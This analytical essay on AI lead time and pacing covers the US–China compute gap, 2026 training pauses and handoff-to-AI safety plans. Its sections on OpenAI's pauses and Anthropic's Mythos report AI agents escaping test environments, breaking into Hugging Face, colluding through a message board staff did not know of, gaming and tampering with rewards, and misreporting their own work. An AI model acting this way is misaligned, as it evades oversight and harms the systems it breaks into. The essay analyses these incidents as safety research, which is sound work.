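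A leader could also cut off distillation by keeping its newest models in-house. *America First* notes that releasing new capabilities more slowly need not slow progress inside the company much. Keeping models in-house would protect the lead, and might even lengthen it, but the leader would not be using that lead for safety, and the risky research would continue where fewer outsiders could see it.

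### Forethought's compute argument

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) examined whether the United States could pace AI development without unacceptable risk to its national security. Pacing means deliberately running frontier development below full speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for research while they continue to serve customers. Parrack assumed that pacing is good for safety. He concluded that the United States could do it because its durable advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, which matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

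RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar argument and predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. They didn't on Epoch AI's index, where the gap in points grew. The commentary's main claim, that total compute was the real American advantage, did not depend on that forecast.

Parrack put the American advantage at about nine to one. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang put it at roughly seven to one in November 2026, so nine may be somewhat high.

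More compute lets a company run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so doubling the compute does not double the speed. Parrack estimated that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. These two numbers are consistent with research speed rising with the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.9. The same rule shows what the American company could give up:

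| Share of its research compute still used for capabilities | Compute relative to the Chinese rival | Research speed relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | equal | equal |

The company could move 71% of its research compute to safety and security and still keep pace. Parrack suggested a middle course in which the company would double Chinese spending on capabilities research. This would let the lead grow slowly and leave 43% of its compute for other work.

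The second half of the argument is about using AI outside research. Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker. Parrack thought the ratio could reach 17. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and China uses half a unit for research, leaving half a unit for everything else. If one American project used the same amount for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left, or 17 times as much as China. If three American companies each used that amount, the ratio would be 15.

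Parrack also argued that pacing might slow progress only a little overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. Its agents had escaped from their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. Avoiding such setbacks could offset a modest slowdown but not a six-month pause, because the setbacks caused less delay than that.

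The estimate that American companies do research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones is hard to reconcile with the history of the gap. If it were right and Chinese companies got no help, the American lead would grow by almost half a month every month. Instead, the lead has moved up and down without a clear trend since the start of 2025. Derived progress could explain this, since a follower whose own research runs at 53% of the leader's speed can keep up if it gets the other 47% from the leader. But 1.9 may also be too high, or the compute advantage may have been smaller in earlier years.

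Parrack's argument also depends on the leader keeping its methods secret. Running more experiments than a rival brings little advantage if the rival soon learns the results. Parrack accepted this, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by copying models or stealing secrets. He listed time to improve security among the benefits of pacing.

### Three objections

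Parrack considered three ways in which the compute advantage might fail to protect the American lead if the United States slowed down. The first is that the Chinese government could order its companies to combine their chips for one project, while American compute would remain split among rival companies. By Parrack's figures, however, if China put half of all its compute into research, each leading American company could match that with a small fraction of its own. A company with a quarter of the American total would need about 22% of its compute if the United States had nine times as much compute as China, and about 29% if it had seven times as much.

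The second objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of American technology policy from December 2026, estimated how the compute gap would change under two policies. Under the first, Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. Under the second, the United States blocks smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraws licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

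| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the United States had three times as much compute as China, a company with a quarter of the American total would still have only three-quarters as much as a pooled Chinese project, so it could not keep pace even at full speed. The first two objections are therefore much more serious together than separately. The obvious reply is strict controls. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic's position is that the United States can pace its own development only if it slows China down in parallel. Rhodium thought a muddled policy between the two was most likely.

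The third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, because it misjudged how far behind China was. Parrack's fallback argument is that even at rough parity, faster research and nine times as many AI workers would still protect the United States. If an American company were two months behind and could work 1.9 times as fast as its rival, it would catch up in a little over two months. This argument is weakest when AI systems do most of the research. The rival, being ahead, would then have better AI systems doing its research, and if they doubled its speed, they would cancel the American advantage in compute.

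### When AI systems do the research

According to Rhodium Group, the main disagreement is over whether full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors unaided, would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. A simple example shows how it could do some of both.

Suppose two developers follow the same path, seven months apart, and AI systems double the pace of research once a developer reaches the leader's present level. For the next seven months, the leader works at double speed and the follower at the old speed. When the follower reaches the point where research speeds up, the leader is ahead by an amount that would once have taken 14 months. But the follower now works at double speed too, so it needs seven months to cover that distance. The gap in ability has doubled, but the lead is still seven months.

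The lead in months grows if the follower gets a smaller boost, perhaps because it has fewer chips on which to run AI researchers. If its research became only 1.5 times as fast, it would need more than nine months to cover the same distance. Qi Ruifeng saw another reason for the gap to grow. In the past, a stronger American model also gave Chinese developers a better model to learn from. American companies are now trying to stop this copying while using their best models to build the next ones, so each advance may help the leader more and the follower less.

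Faster research also makes each month of the lead more dangerous. If AI speeds up progress tenfold, as Aschenbrenner expected, a seven-month lead equals almost six years of progress at the old pace. A leader that stops one month too late will have advanced its systems by ten months of old-pace progress, and its staff will have had one month to test them. The leader's AI systems could also speed up safety research, but people would still have to check whether to trust the results.

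The evidence suggests that the speedup has begun, but not that it will become self-sustaining. Qi cited a November 2026 report by the evaluation group METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mainly because the company used AI in its research, though the estimate was quite uncertain. (Parrack's figure for the effect of compute is coincidentally also 1.9.) In September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI had told Lambert that the data published by OpenAI and Anthropic were not very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. He was most struck by an OpenAI chart showing that researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, doubled every month. METR's report is newer and draws on better data, but doubling the speed of research with AI's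 help is still far from self-sustaining acceleration.

### Why did the gap widen in late 2026?

The lead widened in late 2026 partly because the test changed. Ahmed attributed the Chinese companies' difficulties to export controls, chips and software that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. Qi gave similar reasons and added recursive self-improvement.

The newest restrictions came too late to explain much of the gap. Qi wrote that Anthropic disclosed a larger copying campaign in September and then introduced new technical defenses. The US Commerce Department closed the overseas renting loophole only in November. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so it must have done most of the work on the model before either measure could have had much effect.

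The older limits on chips are a better explanation. Developers train an agent by having it attempt long tasks repeatedly in simulated software environments, which takes a lot of computing power even if training the original model took little. The index on which Kimi fell behind had just added more tasks of this kind. A chip shortage should hurt Chinese models most on these tasks, which is where they did badly.

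Recursive self-improvement fits only part of the timing. METR dated Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, and the gap in points on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled between August 2025 and April 2026. But the gap then halved over the summer, when Anthropic was presumably still benefiting from AI in its research. Even if the leader speeds up, its lead won't necessarily keep growing, at least while followers can still copy it.

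The gap in months also looks smaller than the gap in scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, about a third of the nine months Ahmed warned of. Acceleration can produce this pattern, as in the example of the two developers seven months apart, but so can a difference between tests. Qi, who takes self-improvement very seriously, thought there was not yet enough evidence of a lasting structural gap.

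The next Chinese models should help distinguish these explanations. If the new restrictions matter, Chinese models trained in 2027 should take longer to match American models than their predecessors did. If the gap was mostly due to release dates, one or two strong Chinese releases will close much of it, as Kimi K3 did in July.

### Matching the follower's pace

A leader can slow down without stopping by moving only as fast as the follower would move unaided, a policy known as matching. If the follower's unaided pace is half the normal frontier pace, the leader can work at half speed and keep its seven-month lead for as long as it likes. In a year it makes six months of progress and gains six months for safety work, and it can still use the whole lead for a pause later.

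Misjudging the follower's pace also does less harm if the leader is trying to match it than if the leader has paused. Suppose the leader slows to 50% of the normal pace to match the follower, but the follower can manage 80% by itself. The lead shrinks by 0.3 months each month and lasts almost two years, which gives the leader time to notice and speed up. If the leader had stopped completely, the follower would have caught up in less than nine months.

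The hard part is finding the right speed. While copying continues, the leader can see only the follower's total progress, and the follower may have better models in-house. Parrack's rough rule is that the leader should use about as much compute for capabilities research as its rival does. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping such research at 15% of a company's compute, which would go a little further. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the cap would cut its research compute by a factor of about 4.3, more than the 3.5-fold advantage that Parrack estimated. All the leading American companies would have to slow down together, or one of them would overtake the leader within weeks.

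A leader with poor security loses little by slowing down early. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead of a follower whose own research runs at a quarter of the frontier pace. If the leader keeps its secrets and works at full speed for a year, its lead grows to 16 months. If it slows to the follower's pace instead, its lead stays at seven months, nine fewer than it could have had. But if the follower can steal or copy everything the leader does, it advances at the leader's pace, and the lead is still seven months after a year at full speed. The leader then loses none of its lead by slowing down, because the follower's extra speed came from the leader's research.

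Weak security makes the lead unreliable. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, pointed out that cybersecurity startups had broken into leading AI companies within hours. One of them, Hacktron, got into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. Harjas expected government hackers to do much better, and worried most about the theft of an AI system that could do research better than people, which would leave the companies no lead to use for safety work.

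Harjas concluded that the United States should not let its companies advance the frontier until they can keep such attackers out. A company that slows down while its security is poor should therefore use much of the time gained to fix it. Further slowing would then sacrifice more of the lead, since working at full speed would lengthen it, but the company could count on having the lead when it needed it.

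## When developers had a lead, did they spend it on safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both withheld finished models from the public for safety reasons, in some cases for most of a year. Until 2026, neither had announced a pause in training new ones. A company can keep advancing its capabilities internally while it delays a release, so only delaying capability work uses a lead the way the strategy intends.

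Suppose a developer has a model in-house that its nearest rival will need six months to match. If the developer postpones the release by three months and keeps training the next model, it loses revenue and publicity but keeps its six-month lead. If it instead stops capability work for three months while the rival continues, its lead falls to three months.

A delayed release can still make people safer by giving testers time to find faults and companies time to repair important software before attackers get the same tools. But it doesn't protect against a model that does harm during training or testing. A company can also restrict internal use. AI systems now do part of the research, so keeping a new model from the company's own researchers slows capability work even if every training run continues.

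### Two models held back in 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. It used the seven months for alignment testing, according to the newsletter *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*. More than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous behavior, and OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more often.

OpenAI probably had a longer lead then than any developer has had since. The first comparable models from American rivals, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, came out in February and March 2024, about a year after GPT-4's release and a year and a half after the end of its training. OpenAI could have stopped for a year and still been level with these rivals, though its managers could not have known that in 2022.

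OpenAI announced no pause in its research. In the seven months before GPT-4's official release, it also launched ChatGPT, which brought Google fully into the race. Five weeks before the release, it let Microsoft put GPT-4 into the Bing search engine. Although OpenAI was careful with GPT-4, it did more than anyone else to make its rivals hurry.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. In March 2023 the company said it had not wanted to speed up progress by demonstrating new abilities, and was now offering Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. ChatGPT had been out for more than three months by then, and Claude launched publicly on the same day as GPT-4.

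Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, which would have been worth a lot of money. But it had little or no lead to use for safety, since OpenAI had a stronger model in-house from August. Its restraint also depended on its competitors, because holding Claude back no longer served its purpose once OpenAI had shown the public what a chatbot could do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) defended the decision not to pause in those years. He wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He thought studying the alignment of such weak models was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology, whereas current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight." This agrees with the advice to save the lead and use it late, but OpenAI could not save its lead. By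 the time models were worth studying for alignment, its lead over American rivals had shrunk from about a year to weeks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when, on April 7, 2026, the company gave it to selected organizations to help them fix flaws in their software. The company said it would not release the model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, Gizmodo reported. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

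Anthropic's overall lead was short, roughly two months counting from Mythos's first internal use or three weeks from its restricted release. By the end of April, OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 Pro had about the same ECI score as scaling01 had estimated for Mythos. Anthropic's lead in hacking may have been longer. Epoch AI later found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

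The restriction delayed only the release, but Anthropic also gave up some capability work that spring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three measures:

- In February, it threw away three days of Mythos's reinforcement learning after the model had learned to game its rewards.
- In April, it froze changes to its production training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and put them back only after fixing them.
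- From April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to test whether faulty training tasks were dangerous. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave as much. The cleanup was therefore probably worth the time, although it did not prevent the incidents Anthropic reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests.

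Anthropic didn't estimate how much these measures slowed its progress. The acceleration that METR found in the company's models included the same spring, so the measures probably reduced that acceleration without reversing it. Some of the measures also had commercial benefits, because broken training tasks make products worse as well as less safe.

### OpenAI's two pauses

At least one of OpenAI's delays in 2026 was involuntary. It postponed the launch of GPT-5.6 for several weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different case, in which the company paused staff access to a model trained for very long tasks after the model failed in ways the usual tests had missed.

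On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had been working together for months and leaving one another notes on a message board that the staff did not know about. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for the first time.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also stopped other research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one by one. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, more than five weeks after the discovery, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls.

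OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and to monitor many more of its training runs. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the run. The monitoring, which continues after the pause, uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI also reported progress in alignment. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while the new GPT-6 Astra never did.

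On September 20, however, another OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and sent questions to a public chatbot. The company again stopped training its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The first pause had given OpenAI time to make real improvements but had not been enough to find every gap.

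On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks on its own, but it was less honest about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without permission, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI decided to work instead on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December, so customers waited about two months at most.

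OpenAI did not have a clear lead during either pause. At the end of August, its best public model was slightly behind Anthropic's, although OpenAI had Astra in-house. After releasing Astra in September, OpenAI led by 2 points on Epoch AI's index, which is within the margin of error and equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, also slowed down that summer. In mid-August, it was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on August 31, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the July incidents. OpenAI therefore lost less ground to Anthropic than it would have by pausing alone. Moonshot AI announced no pause and released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

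### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed capability work even though no incident had forced it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

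At the time, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index by 3 points over the best models from OpenAI and Google. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its closest rival, for example, losing a full six weeks of progress would halve its lead.

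But delaying one training run by six weeks doesn't necessarily set progress back six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and use what they learn in the later run. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project modeled the delay as pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post pointed to other sacrifices, including the transfer of many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. It is too early to know whether Anthropic will start in January or how much its rivals will gain.

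### What company policies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules about what to do when a competitor is less careful. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

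The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability prevents little harm if people can already get it elsewhere. This holds fairly well for misuse, since a second model that writes cyberattacks may not help criminals much if they can already download one. It holds poorly for AI takeover, because each misaligned system is a separate danger, and one company's carelessness does not make another company's model any safer. The clause is also nearly the reverse of the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival, since it makes a careless rival a possible reason for OpenAI to take fewer precautions. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in either of its accounts of the summer's delays.

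In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Co-founder Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Firstpost. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Without a significant lead, it would not have to delay.

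This is close to the lead-time strategy written as a company rule, and like that strategy, it covers less as leads shrink. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote, Anthropic may seldom be far enough ahead for the rule to apply, and its own managers decide when it does. Still, the policy would not have predicted how the company behaved in 2026. Six months after Kaplan's remark, Anthropic had paused part of its training while OpenAI was level with it, and in November it delayed a pretraining run with a lead that many people would not call significant.

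### Does willingness depend on the lead?

The cases do not follow the pattern that a long lead makes a developer more willing to stop.

| Case | Lead over the nearest rival | Capability work held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | About a year | None announced |
| Claude, 2022–23 | Little or none | None announced |
| Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | About two months | Three days of training undone, and a month's freeze on changes to training tasks |
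| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | None in public models | Two weeks of some training, over five weeks for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | About seven weeks | Training of the most advanced models, from late September |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | A few index points | Pretraining, by at least six weeks |

OpenAI announced no pause in capability work during the longest lead, while the 2026 pauses came when the leaders were weeks or at most a few months ahead. The obvious explanation is that the danger had become visible. Agents had broken into real companies by August 2026, whereas the worst that people had seen from a language model in 2022 was offensive or false text. On this reading, leaders give up weeks of their lead when they see a reason to, even in a close race. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," and it cancelled GPT-6.1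 Astra the day before its annual developer conference.

A more cynical reading is that the companies slowed down when doing so did little harm to their business. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another incident could have hurt them more than losing a few weeks of training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described them as competing to look the most careful without slowing so much that customers would leave. They also had a commercial reason to fix models that deceive users, since such models are bad products. Less than a week after restarting its largest run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it said was better than Anthropic's best models (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

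Amodei has claimed that Anthropic gave up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The November delay is the best evidence for Amodei's claim, because no incident prompted it. But it lasted only weeks, and it came after a summer in which more than a thousand AI company employees had asked for help slowing the industry down.

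The first reading fits the 2026 cases somewhat better, because a company interested only in appearances could have improved its security without stopping training. But waiting for visible danger is a poor rule, because the plan needs a leader to stop before its systems do serious harm. OpenAI's agents had cooperated for months before anyone noticed. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

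The public record also favors the companies, because they announce the delays they make, while managers who overrule requests for delay have no reason to publicize them. Outsiders also can't tell how long a pause would have lasted if a rival had raced ahead, because OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to slow down at the same time. Governments may be less willing than companies to use a lead for safety. When President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," he described its large lead over China as something to protect, whereas the plan calls for using up a lead to give safety work more time.

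No developer has yet had a long lead and an obviously dangerous model at the same time. When OpenAI was ahead in 2022, its models were not obviously dangerous. By 2026 the leading developers' models were, but those developers had very little lead. The longest training delay any of these companies has announced is about six weeks, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a leading developer to be able to stop for six months.

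## How much lead time do safety plans now assume?

Recent safety plans for a single company assume a lead of one month to one year. In 2022, Karnofsky assumed six months to two years for his hypothetical company. Plans that need more time than one company can gain alone rely on governments to hold rivals back or agree to slow everyone down.

### Plans A to D

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ranked safety plans from most to least political will, with less time for safety work at each step. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company is two to nine months ahead, spends that time on misalignment, and then hands off to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement is "janky." In Plan D, the company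 hardly slows down, so a small team uses the little compute it gets to extract safety research from AI systems and prepare a handoff that might be safe. He added a Plan E for a world where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and the priority is to build political will.

Greenblatt was later one of six authors of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group was known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast in which the leading American company discovers that its AI is misaligned while a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. *AI 2040* instead presents a recommended scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people in every field, from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, also wrote what they called a very rough draft of an alignment roadmap for a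 company that has to make do with Plan C.

The table includes two older plans for comparison.

| Plan | Date | Assumed lead | Over whom | What the lead must pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's Magma | 2022 | 6 to 24 months | Anyone else able to deploy comparable AI | Aligning its own systems, then reducing the danger from other developers' AI |
| Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" | June 2024 | About 2 years | China | A delay of perhaps six months, and military security |
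| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | A few months | A Chinese company | Replacing a misaligned AI system with a safer one |
| Greenblatt's Plan A | October 2025 | About 10 years | Nobody, since an agreement holds all developers back | Extensive safety work and a slow, controlled rise in capabilities |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | October 2025 | 1 to 3 years | Rivals of the United States | A focused safety effort |
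| Greenblatt's Plan C | October 2025 | 2 to 9 months | The leading company's competitors | Work on misalignment and a fast handoff |
| Greenblatt's Plan D | October 2025 | Almost none | – | Whatever a small team can do with little compute |
| *AI 2040* roadmap, Plan C | 2026 | 1 to 12 months | American and foreign competitors | Alignment work before the handoff and a reserve after it |

Most of these figures are assumptions rather than predictions. Greenblatt asks what a company should do if it is two to nine months ahead, but leaves open whether any company will be.

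### How do these leads compare with the measured ones?

American models have been seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average since 2023, well inside the range both versions of Plan C assume. But a company that pauses alone also has to worry about its American rivals. Judging by public models, Anthropic was only about three weeks ahead of OpenAI at the end of August 2026, less than the minimum in either version. If OpenAI had paused too, Anthropic would have had a lead of a little over four months. Plan C therefore works better for two leading companies that pause together than for either one alone.

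The longest American lead over China in Epoch AI's record is 14 months, only two months more than the one-year minimum for Plan B. To follow Plan B, the US government would have to lengthen the lead, perhaps with the stricter controls that Anthropic thinks would extend it to 12 to 24 months. Only an agreement could provide the ten years of Plan A.

### A timetable for Plan C

Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is ahead and that a competitor will overtake it within one to 12 months. The company's leaders will accept very costly measures, such as slowing down for several months. Even so, they lean toward going ahead, and will run a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chances of winning. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than this. Their roadmap has four phases:

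1. Prepare. This phase has already begun. It lasts until AI systems roughly triple the labor that goes into AI research, or can do nearly all the work that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Until then, AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research.
2. Keep scaling. The company goes on building more capable systems and uses them for more and more of its safety research. The systems are now useful enough to speed up this work a great deal, and capable enough to cause serious trouble if they secretly work against the company.
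3. Pause. The company stops raising general capabilities once its systems could take over all AI research and safety work, provided they were trustworthy. It then spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy and good at safety research.
4. Hand off. The AI systems take over building their successors, dealing with outside dangers and making strategic decisions. They start with whatever lead the company has left.

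The pause begins when AI systems reach a certain level of ability, so nobody can put a date on its start. Larsen guessed that systems at that level would make AI research 5 to 100 times as fast, and called even this range pretty uncertain.

The company needs to keep some of its lead in reserve because its rivals keep working after the handoff. Its AI systems have to build better successors fast enough to stay ahead of less careful developers, and each successor needs extra work to keep it aligned. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that this extra work might be negligible or might take ten times as much effort as the capability research. He thinks well-prepared systems with a lead of about a month would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. They could also gain time, for instance by making deals with rivals or giving them better alignment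 methods.

Greenblatt does not expect anyone to know in advance how large the reserve should be. Each week the company reserves for its AI systems leaves one less week to make sure they deserve trust. A small reserve is enough if the systems turn out to be very fast, but it could be disastrous if they need time to fix weaknesses that people missed.

### Why pause so late?

The main reason for waiting is that a month of pause produces more safety research when AI systems can do much of it. Safety research probably speeds up less than capability research, because its results are harder to check. In one estimate, Greenblatt assumed that if AI multiplies the labor in capability research by *k*, it multiplies the labor in safety research by *k*<sup>0.6</sup>. This gives the following results for a three-month pause:

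| Multiplier for capability research | Multiplier for safety research | Ordinary safety work done in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 6 months |
| 15 | 5.1 | 15 months |
| 100 | 16 | 4 years |

By this estimate, a company that delays its pause from the start of the second phase until AI multiplies research labor by 15 gets two and a half times as much safety research from it. The last row probably overstates the gain, since Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind at higher speeds. Waiting also lets researchers study the systems they are actually worried about.

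Waiting even longer for faster AI would save less and less time, because people can't speed up as their AI systems do. Greenblatt thinks people will need at least a few months to work out how to make a handoff safe, however fast the AI is. Suppose the job would take 12 months at today's speed, and people have to do three months of it themselves. If AI does the rest five times as fast, the job takes 4.8 months. If AI does it 16 times as fast, the job takes almost 3.6 months. The extra speed saves only about five weeks, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving the people who test it.

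These limits are also the argument for handing off safety work to AI at all. One reader's reconstruction of Greenblatt's reasoning supposes that a rival is three months away from runaway AI research and that the remaining safety problems would take people 25 to 125 years to solve. The work would then have to go 100 to 500 times as fast as people could do it. People couldn't check work done at that speed, so the company would have to trust its AI systems to do most of it unsupervised. If alignment is that hard, the pause only has to produce AI systems trustworthy enough to finish the job, but mistakes made during the pause would then be very difficult to correct.

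The best time to slow down also depends on how much time is available. With only a few months, Greenblatt would spend most of them at the highest capability level the company can make reasonably safe. With ten years, he would slow the whole process down, spend part of the time just before the handoff, and leave some for afterwards. With several decades, he might stop immediately and look for safer routes, such as making people more intelligent. He also tentatively expects extra time to be easier to get once AI is more powerful.

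Greenblatt and Larsen would pause or slow down earlier in three situations:

- The company may lose control of its systems before they are capable enough for a handoff. Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen would usually accept some of this risk to save time for later.
- The company has such a large lead that it can afford an early pause as well as a late one. They consider this unlikely in Plan C.
- Security is so poor that China gets most of its progress from stolen American models and methods. An early slowdown then costs almost nothing, because China slows down too.

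The third situation may be close to the real one, given the break-ins at leading AI companies in 2026. But one company in Plan C cannot make its American rivals slow down with it, and nobody knows how fast China would advance by itself.

Saving the lead for later also assumes that it will still be there. Measured in points on Epoch AI's index, the gap between the frontier and the best Chinese model halved between the end of April and the end of August 2026. A company that decided in the spring to save its lead would have lost half of it by the end of the summer without pausing at all. The gap seems to have widened again in the autumn, so waiting doesn't always shrink the lead, but it is risky, whereas an early pause uses a lead the company already has.

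The company also has to recognize the right moment and act on it, but Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to keep racing instead. They think people will gradually become too slow to follow what their AI systems are doing, so a handoff will happen without anyone deciding on it. They consider this more dangerous than a deliberate handoff because nobody will have checked whether the systems are ready.

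### A budget for six months

Suppose a company believes it is six months ahead of the nearest rival that would not pause, and that the rival will keep working at its usual pace. It sets aside half a month for safety delays before the pause, such as discarding a faulty training run. It plans a four-month pause, reserves a month for its AI systems to use after the handoff, and leaves half a month as a margin for error. These amounts are invented, except for the one-month reserve, which follows Greenblatt's example.

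If the company is really only four months ahead, it can keep the full pause or shorten it:

| Use of the lead | Planned | Real lead four months, full pause | Real lead four months, shorter pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays before the pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pause | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Reserve after the handoff | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Margin for error | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead used, in months | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |

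After the full pause, the company's AI systems start half a month behind the rival on the day of the handoff. The shorter pause keeps the reserve intact but cuts the researchers' time by more than a third.

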